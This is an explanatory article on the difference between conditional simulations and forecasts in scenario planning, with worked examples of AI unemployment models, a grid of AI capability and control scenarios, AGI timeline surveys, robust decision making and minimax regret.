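# Conditional simulation and forecasting in AI scenario planning and policy exercises

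## What a simulation states and what a forecast states

Scenario planning is a family of methods for making decisions whose results depend on an uncertain future. Planners describe one or more possible futures, work out what would follow in each, and ask what a government or company should do about it. Many planners now apply these methods to artificial intelligence. Officials and researchers play out crises set a few years ahead, and economists model jobs and growth under slower or faster automation. A scenario exercise is an organised activity in which people plan or act inside one or more imagined futures. Each exercise needs assumptions about outside conditions, such as how capable AI systems will be, how much money investors will put into them and how quickly firms will adopt them. The organisers can work out what would follow if an assumption were true, which gives a conditional simulation.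 A forecast also needs a judgement of how likely the assumption is to be true.

### One model, two kinds of statement

A driver is a factor from outside the model or exercise that pushes the outcome, such as the pace of AI progress. An input is the value that somebody gives to a driver in one run. The model itself is a rule for getting from inputs to an outcome:

Y = f(x, θ)

Here Y is the outcome, x is the set of inputs, and θ (theta) is the set of parameters, the numbers in the model's rule that stay the same from run to run.

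Take the unemployment that AI might add to whatever would exist without it, in percentage points. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it equals the share of work that AI automates times the share of displaced workers who find no new job. The share of work automated is the driver. The share who find no new job is a parameter, and the modeller sets it at 0.2. Three runs give this:

| Input: share of work automated | Parameter: share with no new job | Outcome: extra unemployment |
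|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 1 point |
| 15% | 0.2 | 3 points |
| 30% | 0.2 | 6 points |

The table is a conditional simulation, meaning that it shows what follows from given inputs without assigning probabilities to those inputs. This one is a calculation, but a conditional simulation can also be a played exercise. Economists can accept every row whether they think 30% automation is absurd or nearly certain. They would disagree about the table only if they disagreed about the 0.2 or about whether multiplying two shares is a sensible way to estimate unemployment.

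Each figure in the last column is a projection, meaning that it is calculated from stated assumptions without a claim that those assumptions will hold. The term is used most often in the study of population. Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in *The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts*, say that a projection is by definition correct unless somebody has made an arithmetical or similar error, though they think the distinction between projections and forecasts is false.

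A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, which planners use to set inputs. The 30% row might come with a story in which AI agents take over most office work within a few years and regulators let it happen. The story is the scenario, 30% is the input, and 6 points is the projection. A scenario need not be probable. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* describes an approach in which planners build scenarios from the drivers, their relative impacts and their interactions, and each resulting forecast may have a low probability of coming true. Many economists use "scenario" more loosely, to mean the story, input and result together.

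To get a forecast out of the table, somebody has to weight the rows. Let the weights be 0.4 for 5% automation, 0.5 for 15% and 0.1 for 30%. The expected extra unemployment is then

0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.5 points.

This is a forecast, a statement of what will happen or how likely it is, and it includes a judgement about the inputs. Someone who expects faster automation might weight the rows of the same table 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which gives a mean of 4.3 points. The model is the same, so the whole difference of 1.8 points comes from the weights. A forecaster who runs the model once at the most likely input gets 3 points, but this still uses weights, because it amounts to putting a weight of 1 on the middle row.

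A conditional forecast, which falls between a simulation and a forecast, is a judgement of how likely an outcome is if a stated condition holds. The table has a single number in each row because the model doesn't represent uncertainty about whether it is correct. A labour economist may well doubt the model and might say, "If automation reaches 15%, I put the chance that unemployment rises by more than 2 points at 0.8." That is a claim about the world that accounts for the possibility that the 0.2 is wrong, but it leaves open whether automation will reach 15%.

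The rule that joins conditional forecasts to an unconditional one is the law of total probability. In words: the chance of an outcome is the chance of that outcome under each possible input, times the chance of that input, added up over all the inputs. In symbols,

P(Y) = Σ P(Y | x) · P(x),

where P(Y | x) means the probability of the outcome given input x, and the sum runs over every value that x might take (for an input that varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum). Say the labour economist puts the chance of a rise above 2 points at 0 if automation stays at 5%, at 0.8 if it reaches 15%, and at 1 if it reaches 30%. With the original weights the overall chance is 0.4 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. With the faster weights it is 0.82. P(x) is a separate ingredient, and no amount of work on f or θ will supply it.

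Conditional statements are also harder to check against events. In *Analysing differences between scenarios*, Hendry and Pretis (2023) describe forecasts as statements usually meant to foretell outcomes, which others can therefore compare with what happens. They describe scenarios as investigations of what should happen when the assumed conditions occur, though they grant that the boundary can be fuzzy. They give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Early in 2020, modellers suggested that the British policy of the time might lead to half a million deaths. The government changed the policy, and the first wave killed far fewer people. The figure was badly wrong if read as a forecast, but the outcome did not test it as a conditional simulation, because the assumed policy did not continue.

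### Where the inputs come from

Statisticians classify forecasts by how the forecaster obtained the inputs. The textbook chapter *Forecasting with regression* gives the standard classification for models that predict one quantity from several others.

An *ex ante* forecast uses only information available when the forecaster makes it. If the model predicts consumer spending from income, the forecaster has to predict next year's income too. An *ex post* forecast uses the actual values of the inputs, once they are known, but not of the outcome. Its only use is to study how a model behaves. In a scenario-based forecast, which is a conditional simulation in the terms used above, the forecaster assumes the inputs. The textbook's example is a policy maker comparing American consumption over the next four quarters if income grows by 1% and savings by 0.5% each quarter, and if both fall at those rates.

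Giles (2013), in *Forecasting from a Regression Model*, illustrates the *ex post* case with data on consumption and disposable income. Giles estimates the relationship on figures up to the end of 1983, then puts in the actual incomes for 1984 and 1985 and compares predicted with actual consumption. Someone forecasting at the end of 1983 would not have had those incomes and would have needed educated guesses or a separate forecast of them. Giles warns that predicting the inputs can be a major source of error. According to the textbook, the inputs are in many cases harder to forecast than the outcome would be on its own, with no inputs in the model.

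Some inputs are known in advance. A model of quarterly Australian beer production that uses only the time trend and the season gives the same *ex ante* and *ex post* forecasts. Another way to avoid forecasting the inputs is to predict from past values, such as next year's spending from this year's income, but this works only as far ahead as the lag reaches. Neither approach helps much with AI over five or ten years, because the pace of progress can't be known from the date.

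Comparing the *ex ante* forecast with the *ex post* one shows where an error came from. If an analyst using the unemployment model predicts 15% automation and so forecasts 3 extra points of unemployment, but automation later reaches 25% and unemployment rises by 5.5 points, the forecast was 2.5 points too low. Running the same model with the true input gives 5 points, so 2 points of the error came from the bad input and only half a point from the model. Without that second run, critics might reject a decent model because of a poor guess about automation.

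Scenario-based forecasts often come with error bands, and readers easily take these for the full uncertainty about the future. The formula shows what the bands contain. For a model with one input, *Forecasting with regression* gives the approximate 95% band around a predicted value ŷ as

ŷ ± 1.96 · σ · √(1 + 1/T + (x − x̄)² / ((T − 1) · s²)),

where σ is the typical size of the model's past misses, T the number of past observations, x̄ the average of the input in the past data and s its standard deviation. The 1 under the root stands for the ordinary scatter of outcomes around the fitted line. The other two terms reflect the fact that the forecaster estimated the line from limited data, and the last of them grows as x moves away from past experience. The formula has no term for doubt about x itself. The forecaster has typed in a value, and the calculation treats it as known.

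The textbook fits such a line to American data, with consumption growth equal to 0.55 plus 0.28 times income growth. At average income growth of 0.72%, predicted consumption growth is 0.75%, with a band from −0.45% to 1.94%. At an extreme 10%, the band is considerably wider because the past data provide little information about what consumption would do if income grew that fast. The width of the band does not indicate how likely 10% income growth is.

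The unemployment example shows the same gap. Suppose the share of displaced workers who find no new job could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25. At 15% automation, the projection then runs from 2.25 to 3.75 points. A reader who sees only that range may think the matter fairly settled, but the projections for the other inputs, 1 point and 6 points, both fall outside it.

Hendry and Pretis make a related point about comparisons between two scenarios. In a simple linear model, raising the input by an amount δ changes the projected outcome by b · δ, where b is the estimated effect of the input. The standard error of that change is the standard error of b, also times δ. Divide one by the other to test whether the change is statistically significant, and δ cancels. A tiny change of input and an enormous one come out exactly as significant as each other, and the test only repeats what the original estimate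 of b had already shown. So a "significant" difference between a slow-AI and a fast-AI scenario is no evidence that fast AI is plausible. When the future inputs are unknown, Hendry and Pretis add, the forecaster needs a model of those as well, and uncertainty rises considerably the further ahead the forecast goes. (All this also supposes that b stays the same when the input changes, which is a separate worry.)

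### The distinction in practice: welfare models in Washington

American officials were dealing with the same distinction decades ago, when Congress began to demand cost estimates for every change to welfare and tax law. In 1988 two federal agencies asked for an evaluation of the computer models behind many of those estimates, which led to the National Research Council's *Improving Information for Social Policy Decisions* (1991).

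The models at issue were microsimulations, which work through a large sample of families. For each family, as the National Research Council describes it, the program determines who would count as part of the household claiming benefits, whether that household qualifies under current rules, whether it would apply and how much it would receive. The program then repeats the process under the proposed rules, and the difference between the two totals is the estimated effect of the reform. This makes it easy to test variants of a proposal. Between 1975 and 1977, the Department of Agriculture simulated at least 200 versions of a single food stamp bill.

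The panel found that almost all such work answers the question "what if". It called the results conditional forecasts, as opposed to the unconditional forecasts that economists make of growth or inflation. In the terms used here, a bare model run is a conditional simulation, and it becomes a conditional forecast when the analysts present it as their own judgement of what the bill would cost. The label depends on how the model is used. The National Research Council points out that the same macroeconomic model can forecast the state of the economy or simulate the effects of alternative budgets, and that the simulations are much harder to check. Congress may enact none of the simulated options. Even when it enacts one, an error in the projected number of claimants could come from a poor understanding of claimants or from a bad forecast of the economy, and it is hard to tell which.

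The estimates still depended on forecasts. The law required five-year cost estimates, which depend on employment and other economic conditions. Analysts had to base their estimates on the administration's economic forecasts, which the National Research Council says may have rested partly on political considerations. A shared forecast lets everyone compare bills on the same basis, but it can still be wrong.

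The panel argued that a wrong input often matters little, because legislators mostly compare alternatives. If the unemployment forecast is off, the projected costs of two welfare reforms may be "equally wrong", which leaves the difference between them intact. The panel added that this argument is weaker over long projection periods and fails for completely new programmes, where what matters is the level of cost. Legislators also need a believable dollar figure, not just a ranking, when spending has a fixed ceiling. The parties had agreed that the Family Support Act of 1988 should cost no more than $3.0–3.5 billion over five years, and estimates far above that amount helped to defeat a proposed national minimum benefit.

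The same is true of the unemployment example. A retraining scheme that cut the share of displaced workers who find no new job from 0.2 to 0.15 would lower extra unemployment by 0.25 percentage points at 5% automation, 0.75 at 15% and 1.5 at 30%. The scheme helps in every row, whatever weights the rows are given. Whether it is worth its price may depend on the weights, because the benefit varies sixfold with the level of automation.

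The panel also did its own *ex post* test. It ran TRIM2, one of the main welfare models, on a 1983 database with the actual benefit rules of 1987, and compared the results with administrative records for 1987. The National Research Council described this as a very limited experiment, covering three components of one model in one period, though agencies had rarely done even that much.

In an appendix to the study, the National Research Council describes a hypothetical case in which three versions of a model differ only in the macroeconomic forecast they use. Each version has a proper 95% confidence interval for sampling error, yet all three intervals miss the truth. An analyst can give a range that spans all three, but can't assign it a rigorous probability without a probability model for the economic forecasts themselves. The panel worried that unsophisticated users would assume the narrow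 intervals covered all sources of error, much as newspaper readers mistake a poll's sampling error for its total error.

Population projections raise the same problem in a simpler form. The Census Bureau and the Social Security Administration publish high, medium and low projections. The study's second volume, from the National Academies, stresses that none of these is an unconditional forecast, although many users may want to read them that way. Users must choose the assumptions they find most likely, so the person who judges the inputs may not be the person who ran the model.

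People disagree about whether an AI scenario exercise can rely on conditional analysis alone, without forecasting how fast AI advances, how much investors spend on it or how quickly it spreads. Some argue that it can, because planners can run a range of inputs and look for policies that do well across them, and that probabilities for drivers this poorly understood would add only false precision. Others argue that the inputs have to be forecast, because choosing which ones to run is already a judgement about what is likely, and because a decision maker with a limited budget eventually has to weight the scenarios. A third view is that both are necessary, but the estimates of the inputs should be kept separate from the estimates of what follows from each, so that readers can see which part of a result they dispute and apply their own weights.

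## The case for leaving the inputs unforecast

The argument for leaving inputs unforecast predates modern AI and comes from planners who worked on nuclear war and then on oil. They thought that when nobody can predict an input, a planner learns more from preparing for several plausible futures than from ranking them by likelihood.

### From nuclear war to oil prices

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces scenario planning to Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND. In the 1950s Kahn wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, without attaching probabilities to them, and convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes.

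Kahn and Anthony Wiener set out the reasoning in 1967, in a text available as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. They wrote that scenarios can serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. To critics who called scenarios divorced from reality, they replied that nobody can be sure of this when the reality hasn't happened yet. They wanted scenarios to be plausible but warned planners against considering only probable ones, because history often takes turns that most observers would have found implausible beforehand.

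Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, objected to forecasts for a different reason. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that most forecasts assume tomorrow will look much like today. Since it usually does, managers come to trust forecasts, which then fail at the next major shift, when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts had the American economy growing by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack didn't think better forecasters would solve this problem.

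His alternative began by separating what was uncertain from what he called predetermined, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the cities downstream will flood within days, and anyone who knows about the rain can predict the flood.

Wack's team looked for the equivalent in oil by asking what each exporting country would want. Iran's reserves would begin to shrink after about five years at the projected demand, so Iran would do better by raising prices than by pumping more. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had reason to leave oil in the ground. The team found no exporter with both large reserves and a large need for the money. In September 1972 it gave Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. In the first, oil supplies were disrupted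 around 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. In the second, there was enough oil, but one of the scenarios depended on what the team called three miracles: huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to run down their reserves, and no war or accident while the world had no spare capacity.

The oil disruption came in October 1973. Shell's planners had anticipated it but got the date wrong. Their defenders can fairly say that a company that had thought through such a disruption was better prepared than one with a precise forecast of steady growth.

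However, Wack's account also contains many judgements about likelihood. He called the disruption family the most likely outcome. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30% for each region alone and very low for all of them together. By 1973 the team had discarded the second family and treated a steep price rise as certain. It left the timing, the size of the rise and the reaction of governments unforecast. For the timing, it wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came 5 or 15 years late. It used them to measure regret, meaning how much worse off Shell would be for having prepared too early than if it had followed the best plan for that case. Shell's record therefore supports leaving some inputs unforecast after much work on the others more strongly than it supports forecasting nothing.

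The scenarios also changed little behaviour at first. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 set. The magazine strategy+business reports that most companies that write scenarios struggle to base decisions on them.

### Plausible, not probable

Wack's successors turned his practice into a rule against probabilities. Millett collects their reasons. An unlikely scenario may hold the greatest threat or opportunity, and ranking scenarios by probability draws attention away from it. A number looks more exact than the guess behind it. Forecasts pick up trends but miss breaks in them. Teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible, but they rarely agree on how probable it is. The last reason is a strong one for AI policy exercises, because people who expect machines to replace most workers within five years can work through the same scenario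 as people who think that absurd.

Another, more theoretical reason is that probabilities have to add up to 1 over a complete list of outcomes, and nobody can list everything that might happen over twenty years. The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed asking how surprised a person would be by each outcome. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to anything, so a planner who thinks of a new possibility can leave the ratings of the old ones unchanged. Derbyshire argues in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that this theory can support planners' use of plausibility in place of probability.

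Ramirez, Lang and colleagues at Oxford's Saïd Business School write in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". They intend this rule for deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. They judge a scenario by whether it challenges the "ghost scenario", the future that an organisation's current strategy assumes. This test answers the complaint that an unranked set of scenarios is arbitrary, because the planner chooses scenarios for how they challenge the users' assumptions rather than for how likely they are.

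Millett is not persuaded by the ban. He has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with probabilities, and says that executives who are told to treat all scenarios equally instead drift towards those that suit the company's culture or hopes. Asking for probabilities makes them look at likely scenarios they would rather ignore, and makes their assumptions explicit. (Some planners tell users to consider all the scenarios equally likely, but this is itself a forecast, which gives each of four scenarios a 25% chance.) Still, Millett recommends probabilities only where the team has time for them and is comfortable using them.

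### Crossing two drivers

The most common way to build a set of scenarios is the two-by-two matrix. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) describes it as the default technique among consultants and credits it to Wack. The planner lists the drivers that bear on a decision, keeps the two that seem most uncertain and important, and gives each two contrasting values. The four combinations of these values are the scenarios.

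A government deciding how to oversee AI developers might list inputs such as the speed of capability growth, the price of computer chips, public opinion and the number of organisations that control leading systems. It might then keep only the speed of growth and the number of organisations. "Fast" growth could mean that AI does most office work within three years, and "slow" growth that this takes twenty.

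| | Control concentrated in a few firms | Control spread among many organisations |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast capability growth** | Three companies own systems that do most office work, and the government relies on them for expertise | Anyone who can rent computers can run such a system, including criminals |
| **Slow capability growth** | A few suppliers sell useful but limited tools and set the prices | Many sellers compete, and jobs change gradually |

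The planner then takes each proposed policy through the four cells. A licence for the largest developers could work in the left-hand column, where inspectors have three companies to visit, but would miss most of the danger at the top right. A standing team of government engineers who can test AI systems would be useful in all four. The planner can reach both conclusions without saying which cell is likely, and this is the attraction of the method. (Robust decision making applies the same idea to thousands of computer runs.)

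Each cell also needs a coherent story. For a cell that combines fast capability growth with spreading control, the planner has to explain how control spreads if a leading system costs billions to train. One explanation could be that developers release their trained models for anyone to download. If the planner can't find a coherent story, they should drop the cell. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the usual criteria for scenarios. Each should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to the organisation's expectations, and the set should differ in structure rather than vary one base case.

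Wack was unimpressed by simply crossing uncertainties. His first experiment, at Shell's French company, crossed large or small supplies of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged oil market. The four scenarios led to obvious but conflicting strategies, which were of little use to managers. He learned more by studying how the uncertainties interacted, because this showed that some outcomes were impossible. The same study would improve the AI grid. If faster progress needs ever larger investment, and only a few firms can afford it, then the two drivers are linked and the top-right cell needs a fuller explanation than the others. Wack also came to think that six scenarios had been far too many. In *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985), he recalls telling a well-known futurist that another set of six was "impenetrable".

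Ramirez and colleagues describe a recent corporate case that used two drivers much like these. Unum Limited, a British provider of employee benefits, began a scenario exercise in January 2025. Its executives' ghost scenario mostly extended current trends, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. Staff and outside experts received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates high-skilled jobs or that it displaces workers widely, and mapped events that could plausibly lead to each outcome by 2040. The ghost scenario and three alternatives made up the final set, which varied AI's effect on the demand for workers and the extent of government intervention. Executives used the set to test a draft strategy for 2030.

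A workshop of this kind can consider only a small share of the possible scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that six countries form 15 pairs, and that if each pair can be at war or at peace there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. Their program searches combinations like these without ranking them by likelihood. Starting from the state of the world on 1 January 2021 and allowing up to five events, it produced eight scenarios. Five of the 15 pairs were at war in at least one scenario, and these included all three wars that broke out among the six countries over the next five years. This is some evidence that an unranked set can include important events, although the researchers built the program after the wars had started, so hindsight may have helped. In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the program's scenarios included the blockage of March 2021 but not the factory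 stoppages of January 2024.

### The argument applied to AI

Applied to AI, the planners' case comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Experts' forecasts of AI progress disagree widely.
2. No forecaster has a track record on the event itself, the arrival of AI that can do most human work.
3. Governments and companies can start preparing before the experts agree.
4. So planners should prepare for several plausible AI futures, and need not wait for anyone to rank them.

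Much of the evidence for and against these premises is in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). It compares the main methods of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Large language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

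Averaging expert forecasts is a poor way to get P(x), the weights on the inputs, because the average depends on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, the median date was 2116. A similar survey a year earlier had put the two dates at 2060 and 2164. Some of the 69-year gap between the 2023 answers is real, since employers need time to adopt machines that already work. But Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

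Clearer definitions would remove only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and use the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

Forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, but they aren't totally ignorant. Nearly every forecasting method has shifted toward earlier dates. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for AGI (by a fairly undemanding definition) went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. An influential model that estimates how much computing power AGI would need gave a median of about 2050 in 2020, and gives a date around 2030 with newer data. Forecasters share social networks and incentives, so these shifts are less independent than they look. But a planner who treated 2035 and 2095 as equally plausible would be ignoring information.

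AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. The same is true of any unprecedented event. Sarma and colleagues add that skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'.

Forecasters do have a record on nearer-term questions. When AI experts and experienced generalist forecasters predicted scores on AI tests between 2021 and 2023, both groups underestimated progress. Sarma and colleagues report that leading models' scores on MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 to more than 86% by 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. Results like these give planners reason to put more weight on faster progress, even though forecasters have no record on AGI itself.

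Planners have this problem too, because a judgement of plausibility can fail in the same way. AI systems now pass professional examinations, which Sarma and colleagues say would have seemed remarkable only a few years ago. A workshop held before then might well have rejected such a future as implausible.

Sarma and colleagues side most clearly with the planners on early preparation. They compare AGI with the contingencies that military staffs prepare for, such as a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Defence planners work out responses without waiting to agree on the odds. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have grave consequences and would require preparation that hasn't been done. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use AI forecasts the same way, to structure scenarios rather than build policy around one predicted date. They note that a forecast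 of a 20% chance doesn't by itself show an official whether any particular action would change that chance.

The comparison works best where preparation is cheap. A government can afford many plans for a war over Taiwan because each takes staff time, but buying ships for that war costs billions, so the odds of war matter much more. The RAND review makes a similar distinction between policies. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems are worth having whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see policy on retraining workers makes sense only if it is distant. Agencies can prepare policies of this second kind and set triggers for acting, but deciding whether to act now requires a view about timing. Early preparation may also be too slow. Some heads of AI companies expect AGI within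 one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the measures they recommend would not be ready by then.

### Inputs with a predictive signal

The RAND review also qualifies the planners' case, because Sarma and colleagues think some inputs can be usefully forecast. They rate the common signals of AI progress by how consistent and independent each one is, not by how accurately it predicts a date. Trends in computing power and capital investment rate high, as does the general shift towards earlier timelines. The tendency of models to improve predictably with more computing power and data gets a medium rating. Specific dates for AGI and forecasts of its economic effects rate low.

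The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. That growth depends on hardware costs and on investments that companies have already made, so it is close to what Wack called predetermined. A planner could therefore assume substantial growth in computing power in all four cells of the AI grid, at least for the next few years, and vary only what that power makes possible and who controls it.

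Even this risks leaving out a plausible scenario. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and technical progress will continue, though at varying rates. They consider another "AI winter", a long stretch of weak funding and slow progress, plausible, but don't develop that scenario in detail. They name tighter credit and a public backlash among the possible causes. Under the Oxford rule, an AI winter would belong in the set however strong the current trend, because it is plausible and would upset a strategy that assumes continued growth.

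## Testing a policy without input probabilities

A workshop can examine perhaps four to six scenarios, and somebody has to pick them. In the 1990s, analysts at RAND began to work around this limit by having a computer run a proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs, then looking for the combinations in which the policy failed. This is the most developed method of planning without forecasting the inputs, and it lets planners compare policies quantitatively without assigning a probability to any input.

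### Models for exploring assumptions

The idea came from Steven Bankes, a RAND computer scientist, whose *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguished two ways of using a computer model. A consolidative model combines the known facts about a system and serves as a substitute for it, so that users can predict what the system will do. An exploratory model includes guesses because nobody knows enough to build a reliable substitute, so each run shows only what would happen if all its guesses were right. Bankes called each run a computational experiment and wanted analysts to do many of them, with different guesses each time.

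Bankes had given the reasons a year earlier in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), written for the US Army. Engineers can rely on a simulated wind tunnel because they have checked its predictions by experiment, but nobody can run repeated experiments on a third world war to check a model of combat. Modellers often respond by adding detail. Bankes imagined a military model that grows to several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. Each case takes so long to set up that the model's owners can run only a few. The detail makes the model look realistic, but it is no evidence that the predictions are right.

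Bankes compared an exploratory model to a blackboard, which helps people work through a complicated argument, but the argument has to persuade on its own merits. Each run supplies one step, in the form "if we assume X, then Y follows". The conclusion is safest when it holds in every plausible model the analysts can find.

In the notation used earlier, Y = f(x, θ), this means varying the parameters θ and the rule f as well as the inputs x. The retraining scheme in the unemployment example lowered extra unemployment at 5%, 15% and 30% automation. An exploratory modeller would then vary the share of displaced workers who find no new job, and try models in which automation creates jobs as well as destroying them. If the scheme still helped every time, economists who disagree about automation could all support it. Finding even one plausible model in which the scheme did harm would also be useful.

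Analysts cannot run every plausible model. Testing only the highest and lowest value of each input is risky, because the outcome of a complicated model may change abruptly between those values. Bankes accepted that analysts would have to use judgement in choosing what to test.

### The robust decision making loop

Lempert and Popper, two other RAND analysts, recall struggling with similar problems at the time, one while working on climate change and the other on the move of eastern Europe's communist countries to market economies. With Bankes, they developed robust decision making and set it out in full in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003). They call a policy robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by the standards of people with different values. An optimal policy is the best one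 for a fixed set of assumptions, and may do badly if those assumptions are wrong.

The analysts begin by listing the drivers, the available policies, the relationships that the model should contain and the measures of success. They then go round a loop:

1. Propose one or more policies.
2. Run each policy through the model with many combinations of inputs.
3. Search for combinations in which the policy does much worse than an alternative would have done.
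4. Find the few drivers that set those failures apart.
5. Revise the policy to deal with them, and start again.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this on sustainable development in the twenty-first century, using a deliberately simple model of the economy, population and pollution. They first tested 16 policies that made pollution per unit of economic output fall faster by fixed amounts in rich and poor countries. One policy, which added one percentage point to the yearly rate of decline everywhere, did well in all three scenarios that the team had modelled on another group's published set. A workshop that used only those three might have adopted it. But when the measure of success included the environment and poorer countries, the policy failed badly across much of a wider range of growth rates. A crash programme did better in those conditions but wasted money in futures where the problem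 mostly resolved without intervention, and each of the 16 policies failed badly in some futures.

The team then tried targets, with governments adjusting their policy each year to meet them. A target of no increase in emissions intensity after 2010 looked robust until a computer search found its worst case, in which cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as in the past and sticking to the target ruined their economies. The team therefore added a safety valve that relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost went above 1% of GDP. In the last test, the revised policy did more than 2% worse than the best alternative in only 51 of 2,278 futures. The team brought in probabilities only after this test, to see how likely those 51 futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

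Lempert and colleagues say the model is far too simple for this to serve as advice on sustainable development. They also threw out more than half of the 5,000 futures they had sampled because the population in 2050 fell outside a range they considered plausible. In general, though, they prefer to include doubtful futures. If an absurd one turns out to decide the result, people can examine and remove it, whereas leaving out a possible future may mean that nobody tests the policy against what actually happens.

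### Describing where a policy fails

Scenario discovery turns a list of failed runs, which is of little use to an official, into a short description such as "this policy fails if A is high and B is low". The usual algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with the full range of every input and repeatedly trims off a thin slice, choosing the one whose removal most raises the proportion of failures among the remaining runs. This leaves a box defined by limits on a few inputs. Analysts judge the box by its density (the share of runs inside it that are failures) and its coverage (the share of all failures that it contains). The box is a scenario derived from the policy's failures, whereas workshop participants write their scenarios first and then use them to look for a policy's weaknesses.

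*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a long-range plan made in 2005 by the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California. The plan relied on much more groundwater and recycled water and ignored climate change. RAND tested it under 200 combinations of assumptions. In 120 of them, the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The analysts varied six uncertain quantities, but three were enough to describe the failures. The plan failed only when rainfall fell by 10% or more, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and the climate affected imported water more than expected.

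The agency could then work on that combination. One option was to keep the same early investments but check supply against demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This cut the number of failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version with more recycling and more storage for dry years, which had 25 failures. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the plan. These customers only had to agree that the plan was worth having in case the climate changed.

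The analysts chose the 200 combinations to cover the range of assumptions, and a wider or narrower range would have given a different number of failures. The 120 failures therefore do not imply a 60% chance of failure. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), a study of ways to reduce stress in Copenhagen, also warns that sparse sampling can make the resulting scenarios statistically weak.

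RAND used the same method in 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues point out that both agencies assumed Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. This assumption determined the agencies' conclusion, and many people thought it unrealistic. RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses Congress would pay. In the model, the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero. Congress renewed it. Although the likelihood of an attack is a probability, the analysts treated it as one more unknown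 and varied it above and below an insurance-industry estimate.

### Choosing by regret

All this depends on saying exactly what it means for a policy to do much worse than an alternative. Lempert and colleagues use regret, which they take from the statistician L. J. Savage. When results are losses, so that smaller is better, the regret of policy a in scenario s is

regret(a, s) = loss(a, s) − the smallest loss that any available policy gives in s.

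Suppose a government has to prepare for workers who lose their jobs to AI. It can wait, build scalable retraining capacity (a few centres and enough instructors to expand quickly later), or start a full programme now. The losses below are invented. Each is the policy's cost plus the damage from unemployment that it fails to prevent, in billions of dollars.

| Loss | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Rapid |
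|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| Build scalable capacity | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Full programme | 40 | 40 | 45 |

The smallest loss is 0 under slow progress, 20 under moderate and 45 under rapid. Subtracting these from their columns gives the regrets.

| Regret | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 105 | 105 |
| Build scalable capacity | 10 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
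| Full programme | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is scalable capacity, at 15. Waiting is the best policy if AI progresses slowly but a very bad one if it progresses fast. The full programme is best under rapid progress but wastes 40 under slow progress. Scalable capacity is best only in the middle column, but it never leaves the government more than 15 worse off than the best policy would have. The calculation uses no probabilities, so officials who disagree about how fast AI will progress would get the same answer.

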